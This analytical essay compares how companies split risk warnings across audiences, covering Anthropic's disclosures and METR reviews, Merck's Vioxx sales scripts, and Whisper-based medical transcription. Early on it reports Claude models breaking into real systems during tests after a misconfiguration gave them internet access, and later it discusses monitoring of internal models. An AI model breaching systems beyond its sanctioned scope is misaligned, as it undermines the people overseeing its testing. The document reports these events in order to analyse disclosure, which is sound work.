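The disclosure about children is the clearest example of two accurate documents dividing a warning. The help article tells parents about safeguards that, according to the prospectus for investors, have failed. A parent who knew both facts might decide to check a child's phone. The Miami Herald reports that Anthropic had long required users to be at least 18, but that for most people the rule existed only in the fine print. It isn't surprising that some minors got in, but parents shouldn't have to work that out themselves. The company then added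 a section on age checks to its privacy policy, effective 8 July.

The fullest account of the break-ins is in Anthropic's post *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), rather than in the prospectus or the help pages. The post describes four cases in which Claude models got into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A developer setting up a similar test could learn from this to check the connection first and not rely on what the model has been told. Both help articles date from months before the post, so they could not have pointed the developer to it.

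Even this post deliberately leaves out a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in its own testing. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed one of the four cases. Staff found the relevant transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews companies' risk assessments. Writing for another audience can therefore uncover facts as well as split them across documents, at least if that audience asks for the underlying records.

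Facts from different documents can also be dangerous in combination. Anthropic offers some business customers Zero Data Retention, which means it doesn't store their conversations. A customer reading about it will probably think of privacy. A reader who also knows how Anthropic found the break-ins will realise that a similar search would find nothing in conversations the company never kept. Investors have another reason to care about data retention. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic discusses problems with it on page 49 of the prospectus, and lists them among the reasons for a weak third quarter.

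### How far to trust the score

Ball's score depends heavily on her rule for research pages. She gave such a page 1 point even when it held more detail than the prospectus, arguing that a user who never lands on it learns nothing. She acknowledges that this lowered Anthropic's score on two of the six disclosures. If those two had scored 2, the total would have been 8 out of 12. A stricter scorer who counted only facts that reached users in full would put the result for the same pages at one in six.

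Ball was also the only grader, and she chose the six disclosures herself from 94 pages. She picked ones that would each change a decision by a user, a parent or a business customer, and left out risks that matter mainly to shareholders, such as a shortage of insurance. That's a sensible way to choose, but a different six could have produced a very different total. She didn't grade any other company by the same test, so a buyer can't use the score to judge whether Anthropic is better or worse than its competitors.

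Ball's method was also limited because she started from the prospectus, so she could find facts that users lack but not facts that investors lack. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, looked for what investors lack by comparing the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he had assembled with Oxfam. He found that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of skills by people who rely on a machine. The help article that tells users to check high-stakes advice deals with overreliance more directly.

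Mowshowitz, who read the first version of Anthropic's prospectus closely, thinks it gives investors too mild a picture of AI's dangers. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary business matters. Nolan called the same document perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen from a company going public. Both are probably right, because Nolan was comparing the disclosures with those of other companies selling shares, and Mowshowitz was comparing them with how serious he believes the danger to be.

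Ball suspects a pattern she calls the "Audience Inversion", in which disclosures get more specific the further the reader is from the person who bears the risk. Six disclosures from one company are too few to establish this, and the gaps Chakravorti found suggest a simpler explanation, that each document covers the harms its own readers could complain about. The facts about children are still a good example of the pattern, and anyone can check them in the two documents.

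### Public and private versions of a risk report

A reader with enough time could have found everything in the FDA's reviews or Anthropic's prospectus, but can't find what a company withholds from a document. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe, has a redacted public version and a fuller private one. The public version is still 186 pages long. It includes a section on the scope of the redactions and an appendix, starting on page 76, that details how the company monitors the models its own staff use.

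Three METR reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), used only the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, so the public can't repeat their check. If the withheld passages on monitoring were less reassuring than the published ones, someone who had carefully read every public page would still trust the monitoring too much.

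A reviewer with access to the private version can, in principle, tell the public which way the hidden evidence points without revealing it. That would help outsiders decide how far to rely on the monitoring. But it would also be uncertainty absorption, because they couldn't tell how much evidence there was or how bad it looked.

The terms of such a review partly determine how much a reader can rely on it. Anthropic could veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers write that they changed none of their conclusions. Still, if a company can veto reviews, the public sees only those it allowed, and a run of mild reviews could mean either that the models are safe or that the harsh reviews never appeared.

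METR had better terms for a second review, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, telling readers that no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

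A sentence like that takes little effort to write and lets readers know whether they are missing something important. Drug labels had no equivalent. If the Zometa label had included the line "The FDA's review contains data on deaths at higher doses that we have not included here", some doctors would have looked up the data, and others would have asked why the label left it out.

Separate versions also diverge over time. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it dealt with two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the March version, and promised a new review if any differences affected its opinions. Each review has an appendix explaining how it differs from the other. Keeping track of two versions of one report took a lot of work, and most companies have no outside reviewer to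 do this for their help pages.

### Separate versions or one common text

Length is the best argument for separate versions. Nobody should have to spend four and a half hours reading a prospectus, or work through a 200-page system card, to find out whether a child can use a chatbot. Readers also care about different things, so a single ranking of the facts can serve some of them badly. A National Academies workshop report describes a 1997 study in which patients ranked possible side effects first among the facts they wanted about a drug. Doctors ranked side effects tenth out of 15, and their first concern was how the drug interacts with others in long-term use.

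Security is a good reason for withholding some details. An example of something a company's monitoring missed could show an attacker how to get past it, and might also end up in a later model's training data. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason, because the company decides what counts as a secret, and embarrassing facts are easy to mistake for valuable ones. One test is whether a competitor could use the information. Test data on an unreleased model might help a rival plan its own launch, but the number of minors who got past an age check would not.

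Separate documents can also help staff write frankly. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". If every reader received the same text, staff would write it with the most hostile reader in mind, and it might become milder for everyone. General Motors, for example, left the word "stall" out of a bulletin that the regulator would see. Private reports are worth protecting because testers can write plainly in them.

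The case for giving every audience the same document is that it shows readers facts they wouldn't know to look for. It also stops a company from telling each audience only what that audience could punish it for omitting. A parent, an investor and a reviewer can compare what they think the text means, and one of them may notice a problem the others overlooked. The company also has only one document to update, which would have prevented the help articles from falling months behind the research post.

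Reporting the deaths on the higher dose of Zometa would have taken one line on the label. A sentence telling parents that some children have got past Anthropic's checks would fit in the existing help article, and children could already find this out by trying. Neither omission protects security or a trade secret, or saves the reader noticeable time. Of the cases here, only the redactions in Anthropic's risk report have a plausible security reason. Even there, the terms of METR's November review at least let METR tell readers whether its findings depended on missing material.

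Versions of a document can reasonably differ in length, order and technical detail, but each should include any fact that would change its reader's decision. If the company has to withhold such a fact, it should at least tell readers that something is missing and in which direction it would shift their decision. None of these sources tested whether such a rule changes what people do. The rule also leaves the company to judge which facts would change a decision, although some laws limit that choice by requiring that particular recipients get particular information.

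Chakravorti wants Anthropic to file an additional document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm its products do to people who own no shares. It would also cover who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. The proposal has a legal basis, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. His examples of omitted harms are less convincing, because they include a Dutch fraud algorithm and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content for another company, and Anthropic could not have disclosed either as its own.

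A new statement would help people who have no document written for them, but it would be another version to keep up to date, and a parent is no more likely to read it than the prospectus. Anthropic could fix the help article much sooner. Before each release, two people who don't work on the product could repeat Ball's comparison in both directions, looking for facts that users lack and facts that investors lack, and then compare their scores. With six disclosures, this might take an afternoon.

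## How sales teams present limitations

Anthropic's prospectus lists risks at length partly because shareholders can sue if it omits one. A salesperson has a different incentive, because a customer who hears about a weakness may not buy, and the salesperson may earn a bonus only if the deal goes through. A tester sees a limitation as a reason for someone to use the model differently, while a salesperson sees it as an objection the customer might raise to buying, which it is the salesperson's job to answer.

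Answering objections is legitimate, since customers are sometimes wrong about a product and competitors have no interest in correcting them. But sellers consider an objection dealt with once the customer stops raising it, whether they fixed the problem, showed that it doesn't matter, or changed the subject. That measure of success doesn't work for warnings, which succeed only if the customer does something differently.

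### One test, four numbers

A seller can answer an objection without stating anything false. Suppose that in the invented clinic case, each segment has 25 words and each piece of made-up text is four words long. The same test then gives four error rates:

| What the seller counts | Calculation | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Segments with a long pause | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |
| All segments | 100 of 10,000 | 1% |
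| Segments without a long pause | 60 of 9,000 | 0.7% |
| All words | 400 of 250,000 | 0.16% |

A doctor whose patients often fall silent needs the first row. A seller who wants the sale will prefer one of the last two, and can make it sound even better by leaving out the condition or the denominator. For example, "under 0.2% invented" sounds excellent to a buyer who doesn't ask what the percentage refers to.

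A careful buyer may still ask what happens when a patient stops talking. The seller can promise a written answer from the technical team and go back to demonstrating how the software files its notes. After that, the contract is the only place left for the warning, which may appear as a clause making the clinic responsible for checking every transcript. The clinic's lawyers will read that clause to find out who pays for a mistake, but the doctors will probably never see it.

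### What the VIGOR trial found

The drug company Merck left a detailed record of how it trained its sales force to handle a safety problem. Merck sold Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, from 1999 until September 2004, when it withdrew the drug because a trial had shown more heart attacks and strokes in patients taking it than in those taking a placebo. Merck gave a congressional committee more than 20,000 pages of internal documents. Staff summarised them in *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005), a memorandum from the Democratic congressman Henry Waxman to his party's members on the committee.

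The first public sign of trouble came in March 2000, with the results of a Merck trial called VIGOR. More than 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day or an older painkiller, naproxen, for about nine months. The trial mainly tested whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach, and it was. But 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen.

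That is five times the rate, although with so few heart attacks the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.7 to 20. The difference was one extra heart attack for roughly every 170 patients who took the drug for a year.

Doctors who looked up the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* read a milder account. The article left out three of the 20 heart attacks, gave percentages without counts, and described the difference as a lower risk with naproxen. The journal's editors wrote in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that at least two of the article's authors had known about the missing cases four and a half months before publication.

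### The Cardiovascular Card

Merck had more than 3,000 representatives visiting doctors about Vioxx, and after the VIGOR trial the doctors began to ask about heart attacks. On 28 April 2000 Merck announced a new folding pamphlet for these visits, called the Cardiovascular Card. A memo quoted in CBS News' *Merck's Vioxx Marketing Knocked* described it as "an obstacle handling piece". "Obstacle" was Merck's word for a doctor's concern about prescribing. Its sales course made "obstacle handling" the fourth of five steps in a visit, just before closing.

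The card did not mention VIGOR. It used pooled data from trials Merck ran before Vioxx was approved, and showed patients on Vioxx dying of heart attacks and strokes at an eighth of the rate of patients on similar painkillers, and dying of all causes at an eleventh of the rate.

Those older trials were a poor test of heart safety. As Waxman explains, they tested pain relief, and no experts had judged which medical problems involved the heart. Fewer than 300 patients had taken 50 milligrams for more than six months, compared with about 4,000 in VIGOR. An FDA reviewer told committee staff it would be "ridiculous" to show doctors comparisons from these trials of how many patients died.

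The card also didn't give the number of deaths, so a doctor couldn't tell whether the comparison involved five deaths or fifty. Its denominator appears to have been wrong too. The card referred to 3,595 person-years of data on Vioxx, but the research abstract behind it described 3,595 patients who took the drug for an average of 5.5 months, which is about 1,650 person-years, less than half the card's figure.

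The card listed cardiovascular death rates of 0.1 on Vioxx, 0.8 on similar painkillers and 0 on placebo. The placebo figure was awkward for Merck. There were so few deaths that it may have meant little, but the same applies to the rest of the table. When Merck's medical department answered a doctor's written questions in March 2001, it sent the table without the placebo column.

### How representatives handled questions

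On 8 February 2001, a committee of outside advisers to the FDA voted that doctors should learn about the heart attacks in VIGOR. The next day Merck sent its representatives a bulletin with the instruction "DO NOT INITIATE DISCUSSIONS" about the meeting or the study.

The bulletin gave representatives a script for answering doctors who had seen the news, which Waxman read aloud at a hearing of the House Committee on Government Reform (2005). Representatives would describe VIGOR as a study of stomach safety in 8,000 patients and add that "all of the primary endpoints were met". They would then say that the study was not on the label, so "I cannot discuss the study with you", and offer to forward the question to the medical department. They could also show the card, but apparently had to take it away with them, so the doctor couldn't compare it with the journal article later.

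A trial's primary endpoints are the outcomes that researchers design it to measure, in this case stomach problems. So the script was accurate, but it didn't answer a doctor's question about heart attacks, and the doctor could easily take it as reassurance.

In a campaign later that year called Project Offense, Merck told representatives to go through the whole card, say they hoped it had settled the doctor's concern, and move on to new data on pain relief. Representatives also had a financial incentive to do this, since in 2000 they could earn $2,000 bonuses when Vioxx reached certain market shares.

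The most notorious training document, "Dodge Ball Vioxx", is weaker evidence than these bulletins. It listed doctors' likely questions with the response "DODGE!". California Healthline's *Merck Officials Explain Internal Documents Related To Safety Risks of Vioxx* reports that Merck's general counsel called it a training game in which a team that drew a "dodge" card could pass on a question. That may be true, but the bulletins were instructions for real visits.

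Merck added the VIGOR findings to the Vioxx label in April 2002, after months of negotiation. The FDA had proposed a warning that gave the fivefold difference. Merck objected, and the findings went under the less urgent heading "precautions", with a statement that their significance "is unknown". The statement was defensible because two studies of Alzheimer's patients had found no increase in heart problems compared with placebo. But Merck then told representatives to read it to doctors who asked about newer research linking Vioxx to heart attacks.

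A tester who writes "unknown" usually means that people should be careful until somebody finds out. Merck's representatives repeated the caveat accurately but used it to suggest that nobody had proved anything, so it no longer worked as a warning.

### Merck's defence

Dennis Erb, a Merck vice president, told the committee the company had hidden nothing. It had announced the VIGOR results in a press release, presented them to scientists and published them in a leading journal. It had received about 123,000 written requests for information from doctors through its representatives. Erb called the card "accurate, balanced, and fair". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vioxx Risks Not Part of Sales Pitch, Files Reveal*, he said the marketing department had created the card and the legal and medical divisions would have approved it.

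Even one critic, Michael Wilkes, a vice dean at the University of California, Davis, testified that he had seen no attempt to hide the results and that doctors respected Merck more than most drug companies. But he also said that busy doctors don't read the medical literature and depend heavily on what companies tell them. One congressman found this unfair to doctors. If Wilkes was even partly right, publishing a warning does little good when the sales force may not mention it.

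Erb explained the silence by saying that Merck promoted its drugs only from the approved label, which did not yet include VIGOR. Waxman replied that FDA rules don't stop a company from telling doctors about a new risk. Merck had also applied its policy unevenly, since representatives could mention the comparison of deaths and VIGOR's success on stomach problems, though neither was on the label. Erb answered that the card's data came from the same studies as the label. The FDA later refused to add that analysis to the label.

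Merck argued that Vioxx only looked harmful because naproxen, the drug it was compared with, had protected patients' hearts, as aspirin does. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, an analysis published after the withdrawal, estimated that naproxen cut the risk of a heart attack by about 14%. On that estimate, a harmless drug would appear about 1.16 times as risky as naproxen (1 ÷ 0.86), far less than five times. In randomised trials completed by the end of 2000, the risk with Vioxx was already 2.3 times that in the comparison groups. Merck's staff didn't have this analysis in 2000, and many of them probably believed the naproxen explanation, which would have made it easier to see a doctor's worry as an obstacle.

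In 2011 Merck agreed to pay $950 million to settle the government's Vioxx case. The Justice Department said Merck would plead guilty to a misdemeanour over its promotion of the drug, while a civil settlement covered allegations of false statements about heart safety. Merck told reporters that the settlement was not an admission of liability and that the government had found no basis to implicate senior management, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Merck will pay $950M to settle Vioxx investigation* (2011).

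Waxman's staff had no documents from other drug companies, so they couldn't compare Merck with its rivals. The bulletins also record what representatives were supposed to say, which may differ from what they actually said. Merck's consumer advertising and the FDA's slowness may explain some of the prescriptions.

### How far the drug case applies to AI

It is unclear whether AI companies train their salespeople as Merck did. The interview studies of AI teams by Nahar, Piorkowski and their colleagues included almost no sales staff. The cases against two AI sellers, Pieces Technologies and Tesla, were about marketing claims, so they don't show what salespeople are told to say when a buyer asks about a weakness. To learn that, a researcher would have to sit in on sales calls, or read training materials and answers to buyers' questionnaires.

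There are also reasons to expect AI sales to differ from drug sales. A clinic can try speech software on its own recordings, while a doctor can't detect a rise in a rare side effect by watching a few patients. AI sellers usually can't deflect a hard question by pointing to an approved label. But regulators usually haven't checked their claims in advance.

### A hallucination rate in Texas

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. In 2024 it settled with the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, over the accuracy it had advertised. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the product. Pieces claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate"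 below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number.

A year earlier, Pieces Technologies (2023) had advertised a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%. The later limit is 100 times lower. A hospital couldn't tell from the percentages whether the software had improved that much or the company had changed what it counted.

The number of severe errors also depends on whether the rate is per summary or per statement. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At 1 per 100,000 summaries, up to 54 of them would contain a severe error. At 1 per 100,000 statements, there could be as many as 1,080 severe errors if each summary had 20 statements.

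A rate this low is also very hard to verify. If checkers find no severe errors in *n* summaries, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To support a claim of 1 per 100,000, they would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. A buyer should ask how many summaries the checkers read.

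Paxton's office called the metrics "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing. In a statement to the HIPAA Journal, it said that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately, using a risk classification based on severity, and that the agreement did not mention the safety of its products. It added that the industry had no common classification for such errors.

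The company has a point about the missing standard, but its number is less useful without one. Somebody has to decide which errors are severe, and moving some of them into a milder class lowers the rate without changing the software. Readers can also easily drop the word "severe". The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* describes the claim as an "error rate of less than 1 per 100,000", which is much stronger. The Texas Attorney General also treated the two terms as equivalent in a press release, and a hospital's purchasing staff could easily do the same.

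The settlement carries no fine. For five years, Pieces must define any accuracy metric it advertises, explain how it calculates the metric, and tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations. Texas can end the agreement after one year if the company asks. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor the HIPAA Journal reports a corrected rate, so the case doesn't establish that the figure was false. The remedy is sensible either way, because customers who see an advertised figure should also see what it measures and how it was calculated.

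### The name "Autopilot"

A product's name can also leave out a condition. Tesla sold driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", although a person had to supervise the car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles filed accusations against the company in November 2023. According to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*, the agency maintained that the cars could not drive themselves when Tesla advertised them and still could not.

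In November 2025, a judge agreed that Tesla had misled customers and proposed suspending its licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV accepted the findings in December but softened the penalty. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* explains that the agency put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot". On 17 February 2026, the agency announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla had already changed the name Full Self-Driving, and the Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) reports that the company now uses "supervised" when it refers to the system.

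Tesla had argued that the DMV knew about the names for years, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Tesla's complaint about a slow regulator is fair, but it doesn't help a customer who took the names literally.

Adding "supervised" to a product's name is a simple way to preserve a caveat, because a salesperson who uses the full name has to repeat it. A note on another web page is much easier to leave out. The DMV's case was about marketing, so it doesn't establish whether the word makes drivers pay more attention. A speech model's name could also include its main condition, as in "Clinic Notes (not for prescriptions)", although the marketing department would object.

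### When buyers read a model card as a guarantee

Large organisations usually buy software through a procurement team, which sends vendors a questionnaire and negotiates the contract. According to a post on the technology blog tianpan.co, these teams ask AI vendors how long they keep data, where they process it, which subcontractors and security certificates they have, and how much notice they give before retiring a model. The teams also ask for audit rights, incident reports, compensation if the model's output causes a legal claim, and help with switching to another vendor.

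These are good questions, but none of them is about when the model gives wrong answers. The hypothetical clinic could get satisfactory answers to all of them and still not know that long pauses cause the model to make up text.

Sellers sometimes forward the model card as well. The post argues that this creates a different problem, because researchers write a card to describe a model, while a buyer's lawyers look for promises:

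| Part of the card | What the developers meant | How a buyer's lawyers may read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use | The uses they had in mind | The service the seller has agreed to provide |
| Evaluation results | Scores on one version, on one date | A level of performance the seller must maintain |
| Known limitations | Help for engineers deciding whether to use the model | An admission of risk, and a duty to monitor it |

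Suppose a card from March gives a benchmark score of 92%, and the buyer's lawyers attach it to the contract. By December the developer has retrained the model twice and replaced the benchmark. The buyer believes it has a guarantee of 92%, but the developer can no longer reproduce the score. The post doesn't name a company where this happened or say how common it is, so the example is best read as a plausible scenario.

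This misreading is risky for buyers and sellers. A buyer who takes 92% as a guarantee has less reason to test the model on its own data, where the result may be much worse. A seller's lawyers will want the limitations section shorter and vaguer once they notice that customers can use it against the company.

The post's solution is to stop sending model cards to procurement teams. Engineers would keep writing frank cards for technical readers, while lawyers and engineers together would write a separate package of commitments for buyers. Any benchmark score in the package would come with the conditions under which the seller guarantees it and a remedy if the model falls short. This would keep the lawyers from making the card less frank. But the post's list of contents for the package leaves out the model's known failures, so the people who decide whether to buy could know less about them than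 before.

A better package would also include each limitation that affects the buyer's planned use, written as something the buyer or seller must do. For the clinic, the contract could require the seller to disable dictation of drug doses until its test team has reported on that feature. The purchasing manager could then no longer just write "noted" and file the warning, because the doctors would find the feature switched off.

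Buyers can also get around the seller's choice of figures by asking for the worst result in any tested condition, with the number of errors and the number of cases. They can then check that result on their own recordings. If the speech model invents text in 4% of segments with long pauses, a clinic that runs 100 such segments has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) of seeing invented text at least once. One employee could listen to that many short recordings before the contract is signed.

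## What happens when other companies build on a model

The clinic in the invented case could question the company that trained its speech model, but many buyers deal only with a downstream developer, a company that builds its product on someone else's model. A warning then has to pass through two companies before it reaches a doctor. OpenAI's speech model Whisper is a well-documented example, and it has the same fault as the invented model.

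### Whisper in the consulting room

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022, and anyone can download it from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. In Whisper's model card there, OpenAI recommends against using the model in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and discloses that the output may include text nobody spoke. It also strongly advises developers to test the model in their own setting before deploying it.

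These warnings are real but vague. The card gives no rate for invented text and doesn't connect it with pauses. It also doesn't mention medicine, so a company could argue that software that only writes up a consultation makes no decisions. That argument would be weak, since doctors base later treatment partly on their notes, but the wording allows it.

Two years later, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in the Associated Press article *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool. Nabla, which makes the tool, estimated that it had transcribed 7 million medical visits.

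### How often Whisper invented text

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues measured the problem using interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were controls. Both groups retold fairy tales, described pictures and talked about their lives. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, and ran them through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May.

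The researchers compared two Whisper transcripts of the same audio to find invented text. The inventions tended to differ each time, so the researchers looked for segments where the transcripts disagreed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked those segments by hand. This method misses any invention that appeared in both transcripts, so the count is probably too low.

The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Speakers with aphasia pause more, and 41% of their audio contained no speech, compared with 15% for the control group. When the researchers accounted for both factors, invented text was more clearly linked to silence than to aphasia.

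Some of the inventions were harmless repetitions of the end of a sentence. But the researchers classed 38% of the affected transcripts as harmful, because they added violence, false facts about people or a fake source such as a web link. In one, Whisper added to a speaker's description of a boy and an umbrella that someone had "killed a number of people". Burke and Schellmann also report a transcript that included "hyperactivated antibiotics", which don't exist.

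Other people who talked to Burke and Schellmann gave much higher figures. A University of Michigan researcher found inventions in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings. This can be consistent with the 1.4% figure because a meeting is much longer than a sentence. If each ten-second segment has a 1.4% chance of an invention, independently of the rest, a 19-minute recording (114 segments) has an 80% chance of containing at least one. Schellmann worked on both the news story and the study, so they aren't fully independent.

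Whisper had already improved by the time the story appeared. In December 2023, shortly after OpenAI updated the model, Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments and found invented text in only 12, nine of which came from speakers with aphasia. The same segments had produced invented text in 312 of 374 runs that spring, so the drop is too large to be luck.

### Nabla's reply

Raison and Humeau, Nabla's chief technology officer and one of its engineers, answered within days in *How Nabla uses Whisper*. They wrote that Nabla had spent three years and $5 million on its own model because of Whisper's "well-documented limitations". Nabla started from Whisper and trained it further on 7,000 hours of hand-annotated medical conversations. Professional medical scribes evaluate each new version of the note-writing software.

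Nabla also checks each draft note automatically. Its software splits the note into single facts, and a language model looks for evidence of each one in the transcript and in the system's other information about the patient. This should catch mistakes that the software makes while writing the note, but it is much less useful against speech invented during transcription. If the transcript includes a drug that nobody mentioned, the check will find evidence for it there, and the drug will stay in the note unless the patient's other information contradicts it.

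That leaves the doctor, who has to review the note while the conversation is still fresh. The doctor usually can't replay the conversation, because Nabla erases the audio by default. Clinicians can keep it for a particular visit if their employer allows it and the patient agrees. Nabla says clinicians overwhelmingly preferred not to store everything, and privacy is a good reason not to. But William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told Burke and Schellmann, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

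Raison and Humeau added that hallucination had "never been reported as a significant issue" across 9 million visits, with feedback from nearly 10,000 physicians. This is weak evidence, because doctors can report only the hallucinations they notice, and a made-up symptom in a fluent sentence is easy to miss at the end of a long day.

On 30 October 2024 Nabla (2024) published a direct test. It ran the study's 187 segments through its own model, and reviewers checked the output three times and found no invented text. The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than it looks, because Koenecke and colleagues had chosen these segments for Whisper's failures on them in the spring of 2023. A model that fails on different recordings would pass. Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies had also passed on all 187, and OpenAI's own updated Whisper had passed on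 175. The segments also did not come from clinics. A random sample of consultations, used with the patients' consent, would have been a better test.

Nabla's December 2024 white paper, *Raising the bar for AI-powered clinical documentation*, describes how the company evaluates its notes. Nabla and OpenAI have had two years since then to improve their models, so none of these rates is a good estimate for a clinic today.

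### Who knew about the warning

Nabla knew that Whisper invents text and acted on it, but there is little public evidence about whether the clinicians knew. Raison and Humeau describe "clear statements" in the product that remind users to review and edit notes. They don't mention telling clinicians that a tool of this kind can write down things nobody said, or that OpenAI had recommended against high-risk uses.

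A reminder to review, like the help page in the hypothetical clinic case, doesn't prompt doctors to look for made-up sentences. Nabla may have explained the danger in training sessions or contracts. To find out, someone would have to see those materials or ask a sample of clinicians what they thought the software could get wrong.

A warning about Whisper may also be out of date for a model derived from it, because further training changes the model. So it isn't clear that Nabla should have passed on OpenAI's warning unchanged. A company that builds on a model should test whether the original warning still applies. Nabla could then have told clinicians that its tool was built on a model that sometimes invents text, and reported how often its own version did so in a stated number of clinic recordings. Its test of the 187 segments comes close to this, but Nabla published it in response to a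 news story, when tens of thousands of clinicians were already using the tool.

OpenAI's rules also depended on how a company obtained Whisper. A spokesperson told Fox, for *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, that OpenAI's usage policies prohibit certain high-stakes decision-making uses for customers who access the model through its own service. For people who download the model, the card only recommends against such uses, and OpenAI can't revoke a download the way it can close a customer's account. Whisper was used in medicine even under the stricter rule. Fox reports that Hint Health, another medical software company, had added the paid service so that doctors could record and transcribe consultations.

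### The same warning on other websites

Microsoft offers Whisper itself to its cloud customers, so the argument that the model has changed doesn't apply. Its *openai-whisper-large* page, last updated in April 2025, opens with a summary written by ChatGPT. The summary weakens OpenAI's recommendation against high-risk uses to advice that Whisper "should be used with caution" in them. It mentions that the model can repeat itself but not that it can invent text.

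The summary even reverses one of OpenAI's points. OpenAI writes in the card that it expects the cost of transcription is not what holds back surveillance projects, but according to the summary, the cost may limit them. Microsoft discloses that ChatGPT wrote the text and tells readers to consult the original card, which contains the warning, before using the model. Customers who read only the summary will think that careful use in a hospital is fine.

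Other companies and developers have kept the warning. DeepInfra, which runs models for paying customers, reproduces OpenAI's recommendation in full. Hugging Face's *Model Card* for a version of Whisper that someone else has trained further also keeps it word for word. Copying is the easiest way to preserve a warning, but it can also preserve outdated claims. The Hugging Face card still claims strong results in about ten languages, which may no longer be true after the extra training.

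### What model cards leave out at the source

Unlike Whisper, many models are released without a warning. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, looked at the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 and found cards for only 32,111 of them, though those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. Developers had filled in the training section in 74% of the cards, but the limitations section in only 17% and the evaluation section in 15%.

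More recent studies are smaller. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) read 100 model cards on Hugging Face and recorded whether each topic was covered in detail, only mentioned or absent. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched for safety terms in the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models as of 11 January 2026.

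| Study | Cards | What counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liang and colleagues | All 32,111 in October 2022 | A section on limitations | 17% |
| Liang and colleagues | Top 100 of these | A section on limitations | 39% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards of varied models, 2025 | Any mention of safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |

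The rows measure different things, so the last column can't be read as steady progress. A card can contain the word "bias" without having a section on limitations, and popular models have always had better cards. Documentation may well have improved since 2022, but these studies can't show by how much.

Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing any tests, examples of failures or the conditions under which they occur. A company building a medical tool can't act on such a disclaimer. Mamirov and colleagues found that developers often mentioned safety, bias and limitations but rarely described them in depth, while more than 90% of the model cards covered the model's architecture.

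Even a good warning can be hard to find. The 100 cards used 947 different section headings, 97 of them for information on how to use the model. An engineer who searches every card for "Limitations" will miss any warning a developer put under another heading.

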